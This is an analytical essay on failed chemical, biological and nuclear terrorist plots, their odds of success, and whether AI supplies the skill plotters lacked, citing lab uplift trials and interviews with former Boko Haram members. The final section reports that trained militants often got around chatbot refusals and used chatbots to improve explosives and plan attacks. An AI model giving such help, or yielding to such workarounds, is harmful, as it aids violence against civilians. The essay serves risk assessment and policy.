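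Saiyed had more relevant education than the other four men are known to have had. Hindustan Times' *Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed* reports that he finished medical school in China in 2013 but failed the exam he needed to practise in India. He gave medical advice online, ran a food shop and grew isolated after a divorce. According to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, a foreign handler linked to the Islamic State recruited him by promising to make him the group's leader for South Asia. He received about 150,000 rupees, less than $2,000, for raw materials, and was waiting for the handler to tell him when and where the poison would be used. Bergen writes that he was carrying castor mash, the residue that contains ricin, when police stopped him. The Indian reports mention castor oil, which would be much weaker evidence.

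The two American cases of 2026 look less like terrorism. In Michigan, the authorities evacuated Sheppard's building on 10 September, and prosecutors later charged him with possessing and using a harmful substance, according to WMUK's *A 24-year-old man is accused of making ricin inside a Hastings apartment* (2026). Baxter had served a prison sentence for his part in a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge in Ohio and was still under federal supervision. News 5 Cleveland's *New details uncovered in deadly biological weapon case* reports that a neighbour thought she heard gunshots and that Baxter met the officers with a machete. He started saying that he was making ricin in his refrigerator only after a standoff, on the way to a hospital check. He apparently also said that he was consuming it. A federal grand jury has indicted him (Phillips, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon,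 ricin*, 2026).

### Errors, tests and secrecy

A lone plotter has nobody to point out mistakes. Hammami and his wife bought a hamster to test the ricin on, and it was still alive when police raided the flat. Investigators attributed its survival to how he had done the test, and a German official considered the ricin potentially lethal. Hammami had no good way of telling a bad test from a bad product. Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax team had the same trouble with far more people, so colleagues do not guarantee that mistakes are caught, but a lone plotter has even less chance of catching them.

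Testing at home or on neighbours also attracts attention. In 2017 a 70-year-old woman in an American retirement community told an FBI agent that she had been making ricin and trying it on other residents. CNN reports that she pleaded guilty and received probation. In 2008 a man left a Las Vegas hotel room for hospital with breathing problems, and ricin and firearms were later found in the room. The Michigan case also began with a sick person.

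Plotters who seek help have to talk to someone, and that person is often working for the police. The National Academies describe nine American plots since 1997 that the authorities stopped before an attack. An informant or undercover officer played a part in at least five. In one, a Tennessee resident called the state police after hearing a man rant about blowing up a courthouse, and an undercover FBI agent then posed as the man's supplier. Because these nine cases include only plots that were stopped, they cannot show how many quieter plotters escaped.

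Michail Chkhikvishvili, a Georgian who led a neo-Nazi group called Maniac Murder Cult, had the same problem from abroad. He wanted someone in New York to hand out poisoned sweets to Jewish children and children from racial minorities, and he sent instructions for making ricin and other poisons to a man he thought was a follower. Townhall's *Leader of 'Maniac Murder Cult' Gets 15 Years* (2026) reports that the man was an undercover FBI employee. Chkhikvishvili pleaded guilty in November 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Leader of White Supremacist Group Pleads Guilty to Soliciting Hate Crimes*.

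Someone who asks for no help can stay hidden for a long time. An Ohio man kept ricin for ten years, and it was found only after he lost his house to foreclosure. Axel Rudakubana, a British teenager, made ricin before he stabbed three children to death in Southport in 2024, and prosecutors charged him over the poison three months after the murders. In 2004 the FBI found materials for extracting ricin in a Maryland home while investigating an unrelated extortion case. The National Academies call such discoveries luck, and say luck is a poor strategy to depend on.

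Detection alone therefore cannot explain why lone plotters have killed so few people with ricin. Several made the poison without interference, then did little with it or sent it to a politician whose mail passed through a screening facility.

### What the studies of lone actors found

*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) uses START's data to compare formal terrorist organisations with lone actors and small independent cells. The lone actors and cells had plotted less often, on a smaller scale and with cruder weapons. They were less likely to act for a religion or a nation, and more likely to have narrow or private motives. They also seemed to match their ambitions to their abilities, which organisations like Aum Shinrikyo did not.

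In a talk summarised in START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, Pinson reported that lone actors and small cells accounted for 14 percent of 458 events between 1990 and 2011. About 51 percent of their events became attacks, compared with 42 percent for formal organisations. This would fit people who choose plots within their reach, but the evidence is thin. Lone actors and small cells accounted for only about 64 events, so the nine-point difference amounts to about six events. Ackerman and Pinson also found that lone actors tend to get better media coverage than organisations, so the plots that researchers hear about may differ between the two groups.

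Security writers had worried that new technology would create "super-empowered" individuals, able to do harm on a scale that once took an organisation. Pinson said the lone actors in the data "hardly demonstrate the behavior" of such a person. She still thought them more dangerous than organisations in some ways, partly because lone actors had carried out all the radiological attacks on record.

Lone actors and small cells may now account for a larger share of plots. Binder's later count, which runs to 2024, attributes about 22 percent of 593 events to them. If START kept the same definitions, these actors were behind roughly half of the events added since Pinson's talk. START has also revised its older cases, so this is only a rough estimate.

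Motive seems to affect who works alone. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats from Europe's Garage Extremists* describes far-right plots involving these weapons as mostly the work of lone actors. Binder's worldwide figures only partly support this. Of 56 right-wing plotters, 12 acted alone, 13 belonged to small cells and 31 to formal groups. Right-wing plotters were about three times as likely as Islamists to act alone, but most still worked with others.

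Many lone plotters have no political cause. In 2020 Pascale Ferrier, a French-Canadian woman, mailed ricin to Donald Trump and to eight Texas law enforcement officials. She blamed the officials for her ten weeks in detention in Texas, according to The Hill's *Woman pleads guilty to mailing ricin to Trump*. Binder counts five toxin attacks on American presidents since 2012 and regards four as plainly criminal.

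### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, are the clearest exception to the record of failed biological plots. They went to journalists and members of Congress and contained phrases such as "Death to America" that pointed to Islamist militants. The FBI eventually held Bruce Ivins solely responsible. Bergen describes him as one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers. Ivins had none of a lone plotter's usual difficulties because his employer gave him the materials and access to highly secure government laboratories, where nobody would have found it strange that he was handling anthrax.

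No court ever tested the FBI's case, because Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. In 2011 a National Academies committee that had reviewed the laboratory work concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. The committee found the genetic evidence consistent with the FBI's account, but thought the Justice Department had overstated how firmly that evidence linked the letters to a flask in Ivins's keeping. The case against him therefore also depends on other evidence.

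The committee doubted the link to one flask, and so to one man. Those doubts do little to make an amateur a more likely culprit, since Aum Shinrikyo had failed with anthrax despite its money and laboratories. Binder, reviewing START's data, likewise found that sophisticated work with biological agents was extremely rare and limited to criminal cases involving insiders.

The death toll is a poor measure of what a trained insider could do, because the sender used a handful of letters and there is no reason to think he was trying to kill as many people as possible.

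### Why ordinary criminals killed more

Ivins's training makes him unlike most of the individuals who have killed several people with these weapons. Twelve criminals have each killed five or more people this way, 203 in all. Binder judges from public reports that 11 of them probably had no advanced education, but he has no record of their schooling. He doesn't name the 12, so the educated one could be Ivins, who killed five people. In that case the other 11 killed 198.

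Luck and uneven reporting could explain part of why criminals seem better at killing than ideologues in these figures. Binder's wording suggests that all 12 killers acted alone, which would leave out groups such as Aum Shinrikyo. START lists 136 lone actors with a criminal motive and only 27 with a known ideological one. If 12 of the 136 criminals killed five or more people, the rate is about 9 percent. At that rate, two or three of the 27 ideologues would have done so, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 12. The true rate for criminals is probably lower, because failed domestic poisonings seldom make the news, whereas the police often publicise terrorists who have only talked about poison.

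There are still good reasons to think that some of the difference is real. In START's prototype file of 71 criminal events, about 44 involved a chemical, and 39 of those were attacks or attempts. Toxins featured in 29 events, of which only nine were attacks or attempts. Criminal plots with a chemical were nearly three times as likely to reach an attempt as those with a toxin. Part of this gap comes from the law. Possessing ricin is itself a crime, so police record such cases even when the plot never reaches an attempt, whereas a person who owns an industrial chemical usually comes to their attention only after using it. But legal possession also helps criminals, who can start with a chemical they already have.

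Criminals who want to punish an employer or a rival often care little about bystanders, and they have easy targets because any customer will do. Binder thinks such attacks are much more likely to cause large numbers of casualties than attacks on particular people. Ricin letters to a president, by contrast, target one of the best-protected people in the world.

Some of the insiders in the criminal cases only diverted materials or used an employer's premises, while others used their access to carry out the attack. The Hawaiian group that attacked nightclubs burgled rival fumigation companies when it wanted more stock. It also had access to a much more dangerous chemical than the one it released. Nobody has published how many people the group injured, even after a long trial.

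Binder thinks an ideologically motivated group could plan an equivalent attack. It would need the right business more than a scientist. Saiyed had a medical degree but no medical job, so the police could allege that he bought his materials with a handler's cash and built a secret laboratory at home. The Hawaiian group's chemicals were part of its daily trade.

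## Does difficulty, weapon choice or policing explain the failures?

The Hawaiian criminals attacked nightclubs with a chemical from their own trade, while Aum Shinrikyo's $30 million factory never made any sarin. The simplest explanation for the contrast is that most plots fail because the weapons are hard to make and use. Other writers put more weight on policing, or on weapon choice, since most terrorists already have guns and bombs that work. Another possibility is selection, meaning that people who want mass death are rarely able to cause it.

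These explanations overlap, but they predict different things. If difficulty is the main obstacle, plots should fail even when nobody interferes. If terrorists prefer other weapons, few should try CBRN weapons, and those who give up should move on to bombs. If policing matters most, plots should get much further where the police are weak. If the main problem is selection, meaning who joins these groups, even rich groups should have few competent specialists.

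### How the chances multiply

Anyone who wants to use a weapon of mass destruction has to pass many steps, such as finding people, obtaining material, making something that works, staying hidden and delivering it. Failure at any step ends the plot. If the steps are independent, so that passing one does not change the odds of passing another, the chance of the whole plot is the product of the chances at each step:

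P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a plot has ten steps and the plotters have a 70 percent chance of completing each. They might feel confident at every step, but their chance of completing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 percent. With a 50 percent chance at each step, it is about 0.1 percent.

Help with only a few steps can make a large difference. If it raises the chance of passing three of the ten steps from 70 to 95 percent each, the overall chance rises by a factor of (0.95 ÷ 0.7)³, or about 2.5, to 7 percent. But because the other seven steps are no easier, the overall chance would be only 8 percent even if the plotters were certain to pass those three.

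The number of attempts matters as well. If 100 groups each make an independent attempt with a 2.8 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 94 percent. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, it is about 9.5 percent. A long record without a catastrophe could therefore mean that every attempt is nearly hopeless, or that hardly anyone has made a serious one. START's 284 attacks and attempts don't show which is true, because many of the perpetrators used something crude and probably never expected to kill thousands.

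### Where independence fails

The steps in real plots are not independent, for several reasons, and assuming that they are can make an estimate too high or too low. Skill, for example, affects many steps at once. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 90 percent chance at each step, while the other half have a 50 percent chance. The average chance per step is still 70 percent, but the average chance of completing the plot is now about 17 percent, about six times the earlier figure. Nearly all of that comes from the competent groups, which succeed about a third of the time. An analyst who multiplies average chances will therefore underestimate the danger from a few unusually capable groups.

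Shared weaknesses can make a long series of attempts less dangerous than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose all 100 attempts come from the same kind of group, which is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. The probability of at least one success is then about 55 percent instead of 94 percent, because if the groups are incompetent, they all have the same weaknesses.

Plotters can also try again. Someone with two independent tries at a step has a 91 percent chance of passing it instead of 70. Two such tries at each of the ten steps would raise the chance of completing the plot from 2.8 to 39 percent. In practice the gain would be smaller, since repeated tries take time and may expose the group. Still, the benefit of retrying is why Danzig's team thought time for trial and error mattered so much to Aum Shinrikyo. Attempts also affect one another, because a publicized failure can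 discourage imitators or teach them what to avoid.

### Estimates of nuclear terrorism

Analysts have used this kind of reasoning most often for nuclear terrorism, where there are no successful cases to count. The political scientist John Mueller set out the sceptical version in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He lists 20 barriers that a group would have to pass in sequence, including the risk that corrupt helpers betray it and the need for a team of specialists to leave home without arousing suspicion. If the group had an even chance at each barrier, which Mueller considers heavily biased in its favour, it would succeed less than once in a million attempts. With a one-in-three chance at each barrier, the odds are one in more than three billion.

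The Harvard researcher Matthew Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, started from the groups instead. In his numerical example, two groups are capable of trying, and each has a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt in any year, so the world sees 0.6 attempts a year. A group can steal nuclear material from outside, steal it through an insider, buy it on the black market or get it from a state. Allowing for how often groups would choose each route, Bunn's figures give a 20 percent chance of obtaining the material. He then assumes a 40 percent chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it:

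0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

Each attempt therefore has a 5.6 percent chance of ending in a nuclear explosion. At 0.6 attempts a year, the risk is about 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years.

Bunn offered these numbers as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. When he halved the chances of getting the material and of building the bomb, the ten-year risk fell to 8 percent. He counted only three to six known attempts in the previous 15 years, which would mean that each group tried in 10 to 20 percent of years, but he used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. With 10 to 20 percent, the same model gives a ten-year risk of roughly 11 to 21 percent.

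Michael Levi, who wrote *On Nuclear Terrorism*, used the multiplication mainly to argue for imperfect defences. In one of his examples, terrorists face ten obstacles and have an 80 percent chance of overcoming each, which gives them an 11 percent chance overall. If defenders cut each chance to 70 percent, the overall chance falls to 2.8 percent. In a talk at the Wilson Center, Levi said that even a small rise in the chance of failure at each stage could substantially reduce the overall risk. He also rejected the idea that instructions on the internet make a bomb easy to build, since owning a car manual does not enable anyone to build a car in a garage. His "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", as described in a review of his book for the Arms Control Association, is that whatever can go wrong for the plotters might well go wrong.

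| Analyst | What the plotters must pass | Assumed chance at each stage | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller | 20 barriers in sequence | 50 percent | Less than one in a million |
| Mueller, stricter version | 20 barriers in sequence | One in three | One in more than three billion |
| Bunn | Getting material, building a bomb, delivering it | 20, 40 and 70 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Levi | Ten obstacles | 80 percent | 11 percent |

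Mueller's and Bunn's estimates are far apart because of fairly ordinary differences in their assumptions. A group facing 20 barriers would have Bunn's 5.6 percent chance of success if it had an 87 percent chance of passing each one. So the dispute is largely about whether a determined group would pass a typical barrier half the time or seven times in eight, and nobody has data on that. Mueller's calculation also treats the barriers as unrelated, but a group disciplined enough to bribe insiders without being betrayed would probably be better than average at keeping its own team quiet. He is probably right that the chance per attempt is low, but one in three billion is much too precise for a guess multiplied by itself 20 times.

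Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that experts' estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism run from one in three billion to more than one in two. Part of this range comes from mixing units. The low figure is Mueller's estimate for a single attempt, and the high one is Harvard professor Graham Allison's 2004 forecast for a decade. A 51 percent chance over ten years is about 7 percent a year.

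Downes and Hobbs argue that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", which nobody can meaningfully quantify. An insurer can count thousands of road accidents, but an analyst of nuclear terrorism has no comparable data, so any probability expresses the analyst's own degree of belief. Downes and Hobbs would use models to find where experts disagree and then study those points. That seems right, and one point of disagreement is the chance of passing each barrier.

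In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) describes betting colleagues $51 to $49 that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb somewhere by the end of 2014, a bet he was happy to lose. He then put the odds of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher, and none happened. As he points out, losing an almost even bet proves little. If the chance of an attack had been 51 percent in each period, both would still have passed without one about 24 percent of the time. In a debate quoted by Lewis in *More Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi declined to give an overall figure, saying "I doubt anyone knows."

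### Choosing weapons that work

Few terrorists reach Mueller's barriers. Asal and colleagues cite the Global Terrorism Database, which recorded 181,691 incidents between 1970 and 2017. Only 433 of them, about one in 420, involved CBRN weapons.

Terrorists have also been more likely to kill on a large scale with guns and bombs than with chemical or biological weapons. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) puts the historical probability of an attack as large as those of 11 September 2001 at 37 percent for explosives, 12 percent for firearms and 2.3 percent for chemical or biological weapons, with a range of zero to 8.5 percent for the last figure. These estimates reflect how often terrorists used each kind of weapon as well as how deadly it was, so they can't show what would have happened if more groups had chosen chemicals.

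Some terrorists have given practical reasons for their choice of weapon. Mueller quotes a memo from an al-Qaeda laptop, seized in Pakistan in 2004, that advised members to "make use of that which is available" instead of despairing over what they could not get. Zanders observed that earlier poisoners had usually chosen a substance for an immediate purpose, such as killing one person or damaging a country's exports. Armies select warfare agents for military missions, so an assassin or saboteur has no obvious reason to want one.

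Abandoned plots provide a more direct test. Binder traced at least 12 conventional plots to the 32 abandoned CBRN plots, counting only confirmed cases. In one 2016 case, a couple living in Britain switched from ricin to a bomb. The other 20 plotters or groups may have given up violence or turned to weapons that nobody connected with the earlier plan.

But a switch to bombs could mean either that the plotters preferred bombs or that they had found the first weapon too hard. The Sydney cell of 2017 went back to chemicals only because its aircraft bomb had failed. If the bomb had worked, the cell would have seemed to prefer explosives. Its controller in Syria seems to have cared less about the kind of weapon than about which one might work next.

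A weapon's difficulty also affects how many people choose it. Mueller expects anyone who works through his 20 barriers to be discouraged, and Bunn assumes that groups attempt a theft mostly when they see a good chance of success. In Bunn's model, difficulty therefore lowers both the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt will succeed. Binder thinks insurgents' interest in biological and radiological weapons has stayed exploratory because they lacked technical resources, but adds that they may also have judged the weapons not worth the effort.

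A preference for conventional weapons does not by itself explain why the best-equipped groups failed. The Islamic State had mortars, rockets and thousands of fighters, yet it still put money and chemists into making poor-quality mustard agent. Aum Shinrikyo returned to weapons of mass destruction after each failure. At least these two groups were drawn to such weapons for reasons other than reliability.

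### Which groups want such weapons

Asal and colleagues studied the behaviour of 140 insurgent organisations from 1998 to 2012 to explain the attraction of CBRN weapons. They found that groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use these weapons. They think both kinds of attack break accepted rules in order to shock, as part of a strategy of creating mass fear.

The study extends earlier work by Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, which focused on the groups' structure and environment. It improves on that work by following the same groups over time and measuring what they did, but the result is still an association. Attacks on cultural sites might reflect something else, such as how extreme a group already was or how much territory it could reach.

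Statistical studies of the subject also rely on few cases. Asal and colleagues cite Campbell and Murdie (2018), among other sources, for an estimate of about 40 cases in which non-state actors sought radiological materials. With so few cases, one or two very active groups can strongly affect the results.

The finding about cultural sites concerns intent rather than capability, since a group can destroy a shrine without knowing any chemistry. The study partly supports the weapon-choice explanation, because it implies that most groups avoid these weapons partly because they do not want what the weapons offer. But it also means that the practical advantages of conventional weapons would not necessarily stop a group that wanted to shock from seeking these weapons.

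### What an arrest can show

The START and Binder counts don't show what share of serious plots the police prevented. If policing were the main reason for failure, the records should contain many interdictions. They contain some, but START does not publish a separate total. The 309 events that never reached an attack or attempt combine arrests with abandoned plots, failed purchases, possession and mere talk. Binder's figure of 36 for 2015 to 2020 also mixes abandoned plots with stopped ones.

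Even an exact count would not show how the plots stopped by early arrests would have ended. Statisticians call such cases censored. Suppose police stop 60 of 100 plots, and one of the remaining 40 succeeds. Those figures alone do not show how many of the 60 would have succeeded. If the police caught plotters at random, the 60 would probably have produced one or two more successes. If the police mostly catch careless people, the 60 might have produced none. If they mostly catch ambitious groups, which need more helpers and more purchases, the 60 could have produced several.

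The National Academies' American cases complicate this further. A plot cannot succeed when the supplier is an undercover officer, but without the officer the plotter might have found a real supplier or none at all.

The causes are hard to separate even in a well-documented case like al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine campaign. In his 2010 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Bergen says the attacks ended partly because the bombers never learned to make the chlorine deadly. He adds that American forces and the CIA were hunting the bombers and restricting the supply of chlorine. Any of these might have ended the campaign eventually, but because they happened together, we can't tell from the end of the attacks which one was responsible.

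Allison makes the broadest case for policing. He credits the campaign that killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders and destroyed its camps, the doubling of intelligence budgets after 2001, and the removal of weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries. He asks whether the world was lucky or had made an attack less likely. We can't tell from the absence of an attack, because good luck, good policing, or weapons that were nearly impossible to build or obtain would each have produced the same result.

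Allison also asks why, by 2018, no terrorist attack of any kind in the United States had killed more than 100 people since September 2001, although guns were easy to buy and targets were everywhere. The technical difficulty of CBRN weapons cannot explain why there were no larger conventional attacks. Policing might, and so might a shortage of people both willing and able to organise a large attack.

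Bunn's model shows how policing could matter without stopping every plot. He imagined a policy that removed a fifth of the dangerous groups and cut the others' chance of success by 40 percent, and calculated that it would lower the ten-year risk from 29 to 9.4 percent. But he applied the 40 percent cut to the 3.4 percent yearly risk instead of the 5.6 percent chance of success per attempt. With that corrected, the ten-year risk falls to about 15 percent. The policy would still roughly halve the risk, a large reduction for what he called a modest success.

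### Wanting and knowing how

Very few people may have both the desire to cause mass death and the skill to do it, even if the two traits are unrelated. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in a million would seriously try to kill thousands, and one in 10,000 has the skill to do it with a biological weapon. About one person in ten billion would then have both traits, so we would expect fewer than one such person alive today. The combination would be rarer still if skilled people were less inclined to mass murder, perhaps because they have careers and families to lose.

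START's data do not clearly show such a negative link. Binder found that ideological plotters generally lacked technical skill. But degrees in microbiology and chemical engineering, which few people have, were prominent among the plotters whose education he could trace. A microbiologist who turns to terrorism is more likely than a bricklayer to think of using germs, so a list of CBRN plotters would contain disproportionately many microbiologists even if scientists were no more likely than other people to become terrorists. Testing the link properly would require comparing the attitudes of skilled and unskilled people who have never plotted anything.

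The evidence that secrecy keeps skilled people out is better. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both had money but struggled to put specialists in charge, and members of both complained about it at the time. Suppose a plot has ten steps that must all succeed, each with a 70 percent chance. A specialist would raise the chance at three of them to 95 percent, but bringing in an outsider would halve the group's chance of staying hidden. The overall chance of success would rise only from 2.8 to about 3.5 percent, so a cautious leader might reasonably keep the amateurs he trusts.

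Organising ability also seems to have been scarce. Allison calls it the terrorists' "Achilles' heel". He says intelligence professionals gave Khalid Sheikh Mohammed an "A" for designing and executing the 11 September attacks, but few others were as good. He credits al-Qaeda's later advances in bomb-making to one man, Ibrahim al-Asiri, whose best-known devices still failed to bring down an aircraft. If al-Qaeda relied so heavily on a few skilled people for bombs, which its members understood, it would have needed such people even more for a nuclear or biological programme.

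Selection makes it rare for one person to have both the skill and the will to kill, but not impossible. Bruce Ivins had both, if the FBI was right about him. A group can also bring together people who have one and people who have the other, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it recruited Tsuchiya. The rarity of skilled mass murderers therefore protects better against lone plotters than against organisations.

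### Groups that were left alone

Groups that the police could not or did not stop offer the best way to separate the effects of difficulty from those of policing. Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and the Islamic State in Mosul each had roughly three to five years without being stopped. None produced a weapon that killed on a large scale, which is strong evidence that such groups can fail even when the police don't stop them.

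These three groups also got further than most hunted ones. Between them they made nerve agent, built a secret laboratory and fired mustard shells, while Zarqawi's network kept losing sites and people before 2014. This fits the idea that police and armies work largely by denying groups the time to retry the steps they failed.

Difficulty therefore seems to best explain why the serious programmes failed, provided that it includes the difficulty of running a secret organisation as well as the chemistry and biology. Weapon choice better explains why there were so few serious programmes. Policing probably ended many smaller plots early, but its effect is the hardest to measure.

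The protected groups are hard to compare cleanly because each had a different handicap. Aum Shinrikyo gave authority to the wrong people, al-Qaeda spent very little, and the Islamic State was under bombardment. No group in the public record has had competent specialists in charge, adequate money and several undisturbed years at the same time.

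## Has AI supplied the skill that past plotters lacked?

In 1999 an al-Qaeda progress report said that relying on people without specialist training had wasted effort and money. An AI model that answers technical questions might have spared the group some of that waste, and its leaders would not have had to recruit a stranger who could betray them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and others have argued that very few people have both the skill to make a chemical or biological weapon and the wish to kill a crowd with it, and that AI could give the skill to people who have only the wish. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly predicts that the spread of AI systems as capable as a trained virologist would lower the barriers for terrorists.

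Some invented figures show why the overlap between intent and skill matters. Suppose one person in a million would seriously try to kill thousands, and that this intent is unrelated to having the skill to do it. If one person in 10,000 had the skill, on average fewer than one living person would have both. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, about 80 would have both, even though no more people wanted to kill.

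### Was skill what stopped them?

The argument depends on four claims: skilled people rarely want mass death, people who want it rarely have the skill, a lack of skill is what stops them, and AI can supply that skill. The first two are roughly right. Binder found that ideological plotters generally lacked technical ability, and Bruce Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo's chemist Masami Tsuchiya are rare exceptions.

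The claim that a lack of skill stops people is weaker. Most of the criminals who killed five or more people with a chemical or a toxin probably had no advanced education, so they did not need anything AI could have given them. The Islamic State had specialists, a budget and a university, but still made poor mustard agent. Skill was one of several things these plotters needed.

Since the 1990s, the internet has made a great deal of technical writing available to anyone, including instructions for ricin. If terrorists had mainly lacked written knowledge, attacks should have increased, but START's count of them has mostly fallen since about 2000. Policing also changed in those years, so the comparison proves little by itself, and chatbots can answer follow-up questions, which web pages cannot.

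Relying on the past can also mislead. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It discusses Karnofsky's example of an AI system that helps someone make and use a biological weapon, and points out that analysts cannot yet say what such a weapon would look like, how likely it is or how much harm it would do. It recommends writing detailed scenarios and having insurance underwriters estimate the odds and losses. The record of failed plots can help with these estimates because it shows where earlier plotters got stuck.

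### What happened in the laboratory

The most direct test of whether AI can supply the skill is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt biological tasks in a physical laboratory. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group.

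Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Too few people finished to tell us much about the full sequence. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95 percent range for the AI group's success rate of about a fifth to nearly three times the internet group's rate.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the separate tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from roughly 0.7 to 2.6, so AI could have had no effect or made the novices less likely to succeed.

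If the estimate of 1.4 is right, its effect may be larger than it seems because it compounds across steps. A novice with a 50 percent chance at each of ten independent steps would have a 70 percent chance at each with AI help, and his chance of completing all ten would rise from about 0.1 percent to 2.8 percent. He would still almost certainly fail, so the danger would come from many people trying.

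The trial was in some ways easier than a real plot, because the participants had a laboratory and did not have to buy materials secretly, hide from neighbours or deliver a weapon. So even a large benefit from AI would have covered only part of a plotter's work. In other ways the trial was harder, because Aum Shinrikyo's virologist, Seiichi Endo, started with some relevant training and could keep trying for about five years.

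The participants used mid-2025 models, and AI has improved greatly since then. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The result is good evidence that AI did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in 2025, but weak evidence about what would happen now.

Carpenter and colleagues describe an earlier exercise, held in 2024 at RAND, an American research organisation, in which teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. There too, AI models made little difference to the plans. The models were even older than those in Hong's trial, and the exercise tested planning, not laboratory work.

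In a later RAND paper, published in December 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reached a more worrying conclusion. They argued that safety assessments had underestimated the danger by assuming that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They pointed to people who had done difficult technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian extremist who made his own explosives for an attack in 2011. They also argued that people can put much of the necessary laboratory knowledge into words, which AI models can then pass on.

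The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn a dangerous craft alone. But it concerns explosives, and Danzig's team thought that hands-on practice mattered much more in biology than in chemistry. A bomb-maker can also find out quickly whether his bomb works. Hong's trial measured whether a beginner can follow a procedure, which is different from whether people can write one down. On that question, the trial deserves more weight than Brent and McKelvey's argument, at least for the models it used.

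Brent and McKelvey also say that assessments neglect how much AI could help people who already have some skill, a point the trial does not address. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raised a similar concern in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. Its concern was with groups that have money and staff, so it does not conflict with a trial of novices.

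AI may add more danger by helping people who already have some training than by helping novices. If a competent group had a 90 percent chance of success at each of ten steps, it would have a 35 percent chance of completing all ten. If AI raised its chance at each step to 95 percent, its chance of completing all ten would rise to 60 percent. That is a gain of 25 percentage points, compared with fewer than three for the novice in the earlier example. The two-populations argument concerns people with no skill, who are far more numerous, but a group like al-Qaeda in 2001, with a government biologist and a former army captain on its staff, might have gained more from the same tool.

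Researchers have found that some chatbots still give useful answers to dangerous questions, but such tests can't measure what a person could then do with the answers. AI can also propose new weapons. In 2022 researchers at an American drug company turned a drug-discovery model towards toxic compounds, and it generated thousands of candidates within hours. This did not show that anyone could make the compounds or that they would work. The plotters in the historical record did not need new weapons, because known agents were already deadly enough for their purposes, but they failed at making and using those agents.

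### Would AI have helped Aum Shinrikyo?

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that carried out a nerve agent attack, had trained scientists, though they lacked experience with bacteria and with running a chemical plant. This makes it a poor example of a group with limited expertise, which is how people who warn about AI sometimes present it when they ask what it might have done with a capable model.

Endo's case best supports the view that AI would have helped. A good AI model might have made his colleagues doubt that he could make their harmless anthrax lethal, and the cult could have asked it without revealing the plot to an outsider.

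Somebody would then have had to act on the answer. The cult's leaders had ignored sound technical advice from their own members and exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. A model relying on their reports would have received the same false information he did.

AI would have added little to the work that killed people, because Tsuchiya had managed without it. Its advice might have changed the outcome at the factory, where the inexperienced managers could have used a model to find the problems in their plan. But following better advice would have taken time that the leaders were unwilling to allow.

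Aum Shinrikyo had one good chemist and plenty of money, so it fits the concern about AI helping skilled groups better than the concern about AI turning amateurs into experts. Asahara's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, thought the factory needed a few more years. AI might have shortened that time, though nobody can say by how much.

### What Boko Haram did with chatbots

Until 2026, most public evidence about terrorists and AI concerned propaganda. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) described groups adopting AI relatively slowly and experimenting with it mainly to improve what they were already doing.

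Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy disputed this picture in a study published in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two main factions of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. They told her that both factions had created specialist AI units behind the front line. The units put commanders' questions to the leading commercial chatbots, passed the answers back and managed paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves.

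The former members described using AI to identify captured weapons, improve explosive devices, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong. One said that his group used to send 200 fighters, and once lost 60 of them, but had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Trained users could often get around a chatbot's refusals.

The faction aligned with the Islamic State learned all this from foreign operatives who visited its camps between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The rival faction had trainers from other jihadist networks. Jihadist groups had long passed on weapons and drone skills in the same way. Although AI is supposed to replace human teachers, commanders apparently needed such teachers, in person and with laptops, before they could use it well.

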